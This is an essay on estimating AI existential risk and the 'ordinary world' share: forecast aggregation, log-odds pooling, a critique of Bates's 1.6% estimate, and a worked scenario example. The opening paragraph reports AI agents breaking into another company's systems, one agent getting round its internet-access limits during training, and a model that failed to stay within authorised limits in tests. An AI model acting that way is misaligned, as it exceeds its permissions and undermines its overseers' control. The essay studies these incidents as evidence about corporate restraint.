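Events in 2026 give some early evidence of whether AI companies can restrain themselves. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, an agent got round the limits on its internet access during training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company responded with a much broader pause covering its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

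The same month, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it, but neither company committed to slowing down alone.

These pauses make it harder to claim that commercial pressure always keeps companies from stopping, since OpenAI gave up revenue and time while its competitors kept working. But the pauses were short, they followed embarrassing incidents, and the company intended to resume once it had better safeguards. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective computing power for AI grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, even a two-week pause by the whole industry would have forgone only about 9% growth.

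Other evidence suggests that the pressure to continue developing AI remains strong. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions* (2026). President Trump promised in September never to "stifle" AI.

The people who build these systems seem to feel the same conflict. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines" that developers must not cross, though almost all wanted companies to be more open about their work. One professor expected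 companies to try to remove humans from the research process once AI could run all of it, because humans would slow it down. The sample is small, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, but it suggests that researchers who recognise a danger can still disagree about how to limit it.

Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view on whether companies would release AI that could speed up research, ten expected companies to keep it for their own use and only four expected a public release. If companies did keep it, the outside world could look ordinary until shortly before it changed, so a lack of visible disruption would be weak evidence of a low exit rate.

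The 2026 pauses should therefore raise the probability of lasting restraint, but only slightly. The evidence would be much stronger if all the leading companies agreed to pause for a year, let outsiders verify the pause, and kept to the agreement even when one of them could have gained by breaking it.

### Limits over thousands of years

Some people argue that an ordinary world must end eventually. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity, a condition far beyond that of humans today.

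To last indefinitely, an ordinary world would have to stay on a plateau near today's level or go through a cycle of collapse and recovery that kept returning to it. A single extinction event would permanently end either one. Over a long enough period, even a small yearly chance of leaving the ordinary state makes it very unlikely to last. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the probability that the world is still ordinary is about 90% after a century but only about 0.005% after ten thousand years.

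Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that the world economy cannot keep growing by 2% a year for another 8,200 years. At that rate it would double about every 35 years and end up about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's entire world economy. Growth must therefore slow down at some point, unless it first speeds up and reaches physical limits sooner, or a catastrophe ends it. Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion, which Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes. He calculated that an economy doubling every fifteen years would grow by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years.

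Some readers objected that people could keep improving their lives without using more material. Karnofsky answered them in a second essay, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. The objection has some force over a few centuries, because a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. But it is much harder to believe that creativity alone could make one atom as valuable as everything people now produce.

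But even if the calculation is right, it hardly affects this century. A hundred years of 2% growth would make the economy only about seven times larger. If it could never exceed a thousand times its present size, it could still grow at 2% for about 350 years. Energy sets a tighter limit than atoms do. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, in under 300 years it would exceed what 20%-efficient solar panels covering all the land on Earth could collect.

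The same point follows from the exit-rate model. Suppose Karnofsky's argument convinces someone that the world has at most a 1% chance of still being ordinary in 8,200 years. An exit rate of only 0.056% a year is enough to produce that result, and it would leave 95% of worlds ordinary after the first century. Ordinary life could also continue without growth. Growth could fade from 2% to zero over several centuries, and people might have jobs and elections throughout.

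### Sceptics and worriers over a thousand years

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues from the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how far people can agree about the distant future while disagreeing about this century. The study brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, forecasting and arguing with each other. At the end, the median worrier gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

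The two groups' median estimates for bad outcomes within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worriers and 30% for the sceptics. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) says that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in that time. These figures alone don't show that the two groups disagreed only about when a catastrophe would come.

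The wording doesn't support that conclusion, because the two questions covered different outcomes as well as different periods. In the forecast to 2100, existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse that lasted at least a million years. The thousand-year question also included a 50% fall in population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, about nineteen times their 0.12%. The extra outcomes may explain part of that difference, and an expectation that the danger will grow later may explain part, but the two figures alone don't show how much each contributes.

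Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worriers. But the median date by which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the worriers and 2450 among the sceptics. The typical sceptic therefore expected very capable AI this century, followed by centuries more of human control. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that many tasks would still require people.

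If each date is the point by which half of all worlds have stopped being ordinary, the exit rate from 2023 is about 0.16% a year for the sceptics and about 3.2% for the worriers. After a century, about 85% of worlds would still be ordinary at the sceptics' rate and 4% at the worriers', so a forecaster averaging the two groups equally would get about 45%. This conversion is rough because it uses only the test of human control and because the equal weighting is an assumption, as the researchers chose the participants for their disagreement.

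It also counts from 2023, when AI was too weak to replace humans as the main force, so the rates after the trigger should be higher. If the trigger came in 2035 for the worriers and 2060 for the sceptics, the rates would be about 6.9% and 0.18%. The ordinary share a century after the trigger would still be about 42%, nearly all of it from the sceptics' forecast.

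## Combining the estimates and using them in a risk figure

The sceptics and worriers in the Forecasting Research Institute's study answered the same questions, so it made sense to average their forecasts. Averaging rarely works for the other estimates. Economists' forecasts put the ordinary share above 90% twenty years after rapid AI progress, if growth is the only test. AI researchers' answers put it at no more than 20% thirty years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), if a tenfold increase in the pace of technology would end the ordinary world. The average of the two, 55%, isn't the probability of any single outcome, because the figures have different triggers, tests and horizons.

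The estimates' different time horizons are the easiest to adjust for. If the chance of leaving the ordinary world is the same each year, a 90% chance of it lasting twenty years becomes 77% over fifty, and a 20% chance of it lasting thirty years becomes 7% over fifty. The tests for whether the world is still ordinary are harder to reconcile. Technology could improve ten times faster without output growing by 30% a year, so the economists and the AI researchers could both be right about the same world. A forecaster has to choose one test and then judge how each group would have answered it.

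It also helps to use each source only for the part of the problem it can inform. The record of past inventions is evidence about what happens if AI spreads as electricity did, and growth models are evidence about what happens if AI replaces human labour. Neither can show which will happen, so the forecaster needs to estimate that separately.

### Sources that share information

Even after conversion, two sources may partly repeat each other. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both the LEAP survey and the study of economists, and both included superforecasters. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to the same errors.

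A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that n forecasts are equally accurate and that the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ (rho), where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging them is then as good as averaging this many independent forecasts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, five forecasts are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth slightly less than two. Another survey of the same community therefore improves an estimate much less than one source with a different kind of evidence.

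We also have no good track record to use for weighting the sources. Sarma and colleagues find no evidence about whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more for predicting AGI. They cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts'. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point if closely related sources share a single weight.

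### Two ways to average

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average the probabilities. The main alternative, which Freitas-Groff also used, is the geometric average of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 75% is odds of 3, and 10% is odds of 1/9. To combine n forecasts, the forecaster multiplies their odds, takes the nth root and converts the answer back into a probability. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds.

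For forecasts of 75% and 10%, the average probability is 42.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives 36.6%. If the lower forecast were 0.1%, the average probability would be 37.6%, but averaging the log-odds would give only 5.2%.

Supporters of averaging log-odds like that it gives extreme estimates more weight, because somebody who gives a figure as low as 0.1% may know something important. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that the extreme figure may come from somebody unreliable. One such person can move an average of log-odds as far as they like, but has only a limited effect on an average of probabilities.

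The essay's main objection is that combining estimates by log-odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. This matters here because a risk estimate has to divide the future into ordinary worlds, catastrophes and other transformed worlds. In the table, two invented forecasters each divide it this way.

| | Ordinary | Catastrophe | Other transformed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 75% | 5% | 20% | 100% |
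| Forecaster B | 10% | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Average of the probabilities | 42.5% | 17.5% | 40% | 100% |
| Average of the log-odds, one outcome at a time | 37% | 13% | 38% | 88% |
| Geometric pool of all three outcomes | 37% | 16% | 47% | 100% |

Averaging the log-odds gives probabilities that add up to only 88%. The last row corrects this with a method that Pettigrew and Weisberg define for any number of outcomes in *Geometric Pooling*. It takes the square root of the product of the two probabilities for each outcome, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. But they point out that the forecaster must first choose the list of outcomes, and the answer depends on that list. With only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" on the list, the pooled risk is 13%. Dividing "no catastrophe" into two parts raises it to 16%, although neither forecaster has changed their mind.

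Averaging log-odds can still give more accurate forecasts. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* described a simulation in which every expert watches the same evidence arrive but stops watching at a random time. Those who stop later tend to know more and give more extreme forecasts, so giving extreme forecasts more influence, as averaging log-odds does, helps. The commenter added that log-odds had also done better on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. These results are a good reason to average log-odds when combining people's overall opinions about a single event, especially if those people have a record of accurate forecasts.

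Averaging the probabilities is correct when the forecasts come from rival accounts of the world and only one can be true, as with the two reference classes for AI. For the same reason, someone who doesn't know which of two coins they hold should average the coins' chances of landing heads.

Averaging estimates gives the wrong answer when people have gathered separate evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. Each expert's evidence is three times as likely if the event won't happen as if it will. Together, the evidence is nine times as likely, so the combined estimate should be 10%, whereas averaging gives 25%. If both had instead started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined estimate should be 50%. A forecaster therefore needs to know each expert's starting estimate as well as the final one.

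Pettigrew and Weisberg compare how the two methods handle separate evidence in a simple case. One person sees a coin land heads 70 times in 100 tosses, and another sees 30 heads in a different 100. Together they have 100 heads in 200 tosses, which suggests the coin is close to fair. If they average their probabilities for each possible bias of the coin, they conclude that it is probably biased one way or the other. If they pool those probabilities geometrically, they correctly conclude that it is close to fair, but only as confidently as 100 tosses would justify.

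For the next toss, however, averaging their predictions gives almost exactly the right answer. Likewise, if two forecasters have studied different past inventions, and about the same number each, the average of their ordinary shares will be close to the figure they would get by pooling all the cases.

### Alex Bates's 1.6%

The choice of average can make a risk estimate several times higher or lower. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates estimated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from an AGI that escapes human control. He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject, using a model by Joe Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six conditions to hold. For example, safe AI must be harder to build than unsafe AI, and people must fail to contain an AI that misbehaves.

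Bates pooled the answers to each step and multiplied the six results, which gave a risk of 18.7%. He thought this figure ignored how uncertain people were about each step, so he borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to explain why humanity sees no sign of aliens. For each step, he picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers to make an artificial forecast. He did this 5,000 times.

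Slightly more than half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, because one low answer makes the whole product small. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and the sixth answer can't raise that. The 1.6% comes from averaging the log-odds of all 5,000 forecasts.

Critics objected that 1.6% can't be the right probability for a bet. Bates treats each artificial forecast as the risk in a world we might live in, and we live in only one of those worlds. If 500 civilisations each faced a 1% risk of catastrophe and another 500 each faced a 39% risk, on average 5 of the first group and 195 of the second would meet catastrophe, or 20% of the total. Averaging the log-odds gives 7.4%, so anyone who sold insurance at that price would lose heavily.

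Bates's own results lead to the same conclusion. About 5% of his artificial forecasts put the risk at 50% or more. If the forecasts describe possible worlds, those worlds alone make the probability of catastrophe at least 2.5%, which is more than 1.6%. The ordinary average of the 5,000 forecasts is about 9.7%.

Bates cared more about the range of possible risks than about any single average. He argued that people should prepare one plan for a world where AI is fairly safe and another for a world where it is very dangerous, and spend more on finding out which they live in. This is sensible if research can tell the two apart. But the range alone doesn't show how much good a safety programme would do. For example, if the high-risk worlds are dangerous because careless companies will be able to build AGI, a government might be able to make them low-risk.

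The random mixing may also make the estimate too low. Bates acknowledged that his method works badly when the answers to different steps are related. Suppose one person gives 90% for each of two steps and another gives 10% for each. Their forecasts for both steps together are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 25%, because half of the combinations pair one person's 90% with the other's 10%, which gives only 9%.

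Multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain steps makes the final outcome look unlikely, whatever it is. A sceptic could apply this method to the ordinary outcome by listing six dangers that the world must survive to stay ordinary. With an 80% chance of surviving each, the probability of an ordinary outcome would be about 26%, and a few very low answers in a survey would make it far lower. Using the method for both outcomes could therefore make catastrophe and an ordinary world both seem improbable, just because of how someone arranged the questions.

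### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. They show how to do the calculation, and nobody should quote them as a forecast.

The trigger is HLMI, and a forecaster considers three accounts of what would happen over a horizon of fifty years after it. In slow diffusion, companies and governments take decades to make full use of AI, as factories did with electricity. In fast substitution, AI quickly replaces human labour, including the work of installing AI. In deliberate restraint, governments or companies keep the most capable systems out of most uses or stop building stronger ones.

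| Scenario | Probability of the scenario | Ordinary share within it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Fast substitution | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Deliberate restraint | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.44 |

The 0.75 is slightly below the 82% that past inventions suggest, because AI may be more disruptive than most of them. The 0.10 allows for a slow start, and the 0.50 reflects ignorance about whether anyone could enforce restraint for fifty years. The total is a weighted average of the three shares. Averaging their log-odds with the same weights would give 0.39.

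The weighted average is correct only if the scenarios don't overlap. A world where AI starts to replace workers quickly and governments then ban it could count as either fast substitution or deliberate restraint, so the forecaster has to decide which before assigning weights.

The remaining 0.56 is the probability of a transformed world. Suppose this divides into 0.20 for existential catastrophe and 0.36 for everything else, from near-utopia to a world that is merely very strange. This split also needs its own evidence, because the ordinary share was calculated without estimating how bad the transformed worlds would be.

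### From the ordinary share to the total risk

The 20% risk calculated so far covers only the first fifty years after the trigger. The 44% of worlds that are still ordinary at that point could have a catastrophe later. If a quarter of them eventually do, that adds 0.44 × 0.25 = 0.11, which brings the total risk to 31%.

Suppose the forecaster finds the case for rapid change more convincing and changes the weights to 0.2 for slow diffusion, 0.6 for fast substitution and 0.2 for restraint. The ordinary share falls to 0.31. If the same fraction of transformed worlds are catastrophes, the risk within fifty years rises from 0.20 to about 0.25, while the later risk falls from 0.11 to 0.08. The total rises only to about 0.32.

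Why does such a large change in the ordinary share make so little difference? The total risk is:

total risk = (1 − s) × c + s × f

Here s is the ordinary share, c is the fraction of transformed worlds that are catastrophes (0.20/0.56, or about 36%), and f is the fraction of ordinary worlds that later meet catastrophe (25%). Lowering s moves some worlds from a group with a 25% risk to a group with a 36% risk, which are close enough that the total barely changes. The timing changes more, with the share of the total risk that falls within the first fifty years rising from about 65% in the original example to about 76%.

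The result depends on f, as the next table shows.

| Ordinary worlds that later meet catastrophe (f) | Total risk if the ordinary share is 44% | Total risk if it is 31% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 25% |
| 25% | 31% | 32% |
| 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 60% | 46% | 43% |

If f is close to zero, a world that is still ordinary at the horizon is safe, and a higher ordinary share reduces the total risk as well as delaying it. The value of f could be that low if people used the fifty years to learn how to control AI, or if AI stopped improving and they found defences against the dangers that remained. But if f is 60%, a higher ordinary share raises the total risk. By the horizon, cheaper AI might have put dangerous abilities in many hands, or people might have become careless after decades without a disaster.

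An f of 36%, equal to c, corresponds to the view that every ordinary world is eventually transformed and that those later transformations are just as dangerous as the earlier ones. The ordinary share then has no effect on the total, because ordinary decades only postpone the danger. The 25% in the example would fit a forecaster who thinks that 70% of ordinary worlds will eventually be transformed, with catastrophe in 36% of those cases.

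The ordinary share also matters more if fast change is more dangerous than slow change. Suppose half of the transformed worlds under fast substitution are catastrophes, but only a tenth of those under the other two scenarios. The original weights still give a risk of 0.20 within fifty years and a total of 0.31. The new weights raise the risk within fifty years to about 0.29 and the total to about 0.36, instead of 0.32. A forecaster who changes the weights should therefore check whether c ought to change too.

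The total of 0.31 leaves out catastrophes that strike transformed worlds after the horizon. If a tenth of the 0.36 assigned to those worlds later ended in catastrophe, the total would be about 0.35. The 0.31 is also conditional on HLMI. If HLMI has a 70% chance of ever arriving, the unconditional risk from these futures is 0.7 × 0.31, or about 22%. Three people who report 20%, 31% and 22% may therefore hold the same underlying estimates and differ only in whether they count the years after the horizon and whether they condition on HLMI.

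### If the world stays ordinary forever

The example counts ordinary worlds that never meet disaster as good outcomes. Under Bostrom's definition, however, any of these worlds that stay ordinary forever are existential catastrophes, whether people were forced to stop advancing or stopped willingly.

Under Ord's definition, whether a world that stays ordinary counts as an existential catastrophe depends on why it stays that way. People who could build a far better future but keep deciding not to still have their long-term potential. They would have lost it if a world government had made further progress impossible for all later generations.

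Suppose a tenth of the ordinary worlds in the example, or 0.044 of all futures, stay ordinary forever. Under Bostrom's definition, the total risk rises from 0.31 to about 0.35. Under Ord's, it rises only to about 0.33 if people in half of those worlds could still choose something else. The adjustment is small because few of the ordinary worlds stay ordinary forever, but it would be large for someone who thought restraint was both likely and irreversible.

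This is a problem for supporters of restraint, because an irreversible ban on stronger AI might prevent extinction and still be a catastrophe by either definition, if humanity needed such AI to achieve most of what it could. A ban that later generations could lift would not be a catastrophe under Ord's definition, but it would be easier to break. Many people would say that a comfortable world of eight billion people is no catastrophe, whatever else humanity might have achieved. Since this is a disagreement about values, a forecaster should report the probability of permanent stagnation separately and let readers decide whether to add it to the risk figure.

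### A checklist

Most of the common errors push the result in a predictable direction.

| Error | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Defining the trigger by its effects on the world | Ordinary share too low, often zero |
| Using a forecast that doesn't assume the trigger | Ordinary share usually too high |
| Subtracting the probability of catastrophe from 100% | Ordinary share too high |
| Reading a "neutral" effect as an ordinary world | Ordinary share too high or too low |
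| Using a ten-year figure for a whole century | Ordinary share too high |
| Averaging exit rates instead of ordinary shares | Ordinary share too low, especially over long periods |
| Averaging log-odds across scenarios when only one can be true | Ordinary share too close to that of the most extreme scenario |
| Counting related sources as independent | Too much confidence, in either direction |
| Treating worlds that are ordinary at the horizon as safe | Total risk too low |
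| Treating every transformed world as a catastrophe | Total risk too high |

A forecaster should use new evidence to update the scenario weights, then recalculate the ordinary share from them. Suppose most large firms reorganise around AI within a year, and the forecaster thinks this was twice as likely under fast substitution as under either of the other scenarios. By Bayes' rule, the weights in the example change from 0.4 to about 0.29 for slow diffusion, from 0.4 to about 0.57 for fast substitution, and from 0.2 to about 0.14 for restraint. The ordinary share falls from 44% to 34%.

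The ordinary share already assumes that HLMI has arrived, so evidence that HLMI will come sooner does not necessarily lower it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Either event would bring the trigger closer, but it should lower the ordinary share only if it also makes rapid progress after the trigger more likely.

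They also advise against treating any single threshold as an automatic alarm. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests whose designers expected them to last for years, yet no single result changed government policy dramatically. The table shows which way each observation should move the ordinary share if nothing else changes. If several observations have the same cause, the forecaster should count them only once.

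| Observation | Ordinary share | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores higher on benchmarks | Little change | This mainly brings the trigger closer |
| Firms let AI run whole departments and finish reorganising within months | Down | AI can help with its own adoption |
| AI that could reorganise a firm is on sale for years, but productivity barely rises | Up | The delays don't depend only on what AI can do |
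| AI does most AI research, and progress speeds up sharply | Down | Stronger AI would soon follow the trigger |
| AI does most AI research, but progress doesn't speed up | Up | Experiments or computing power are holding it back |
| Much larger training runs stop producing better systems | Up | Stronger AI may take longer to arrive |
| Cheap robots can do most physical work | Down | Fewer tasks depend on people |
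| AI can carry out a biological or cyber attack with little expert help | Down | More people could end the ordinary world |
| Rival countries verify a long pause and keep to it at a real cost | Up | Lasting restraint is more plausible |
| Governments replace officials and soldiers with AI, and voters can't reverse it | Down | People are losing control of their institutions |
| Long-term real interest rates rise, and neither debt nor inflation policy explains it | Slightly down | Investors may expect much faster growth, or disaster |
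| Many years pass after the trigger without a transformation | Up for the years that follow, unless much stronger AI arrives | Most fragile worlds would already have changed |
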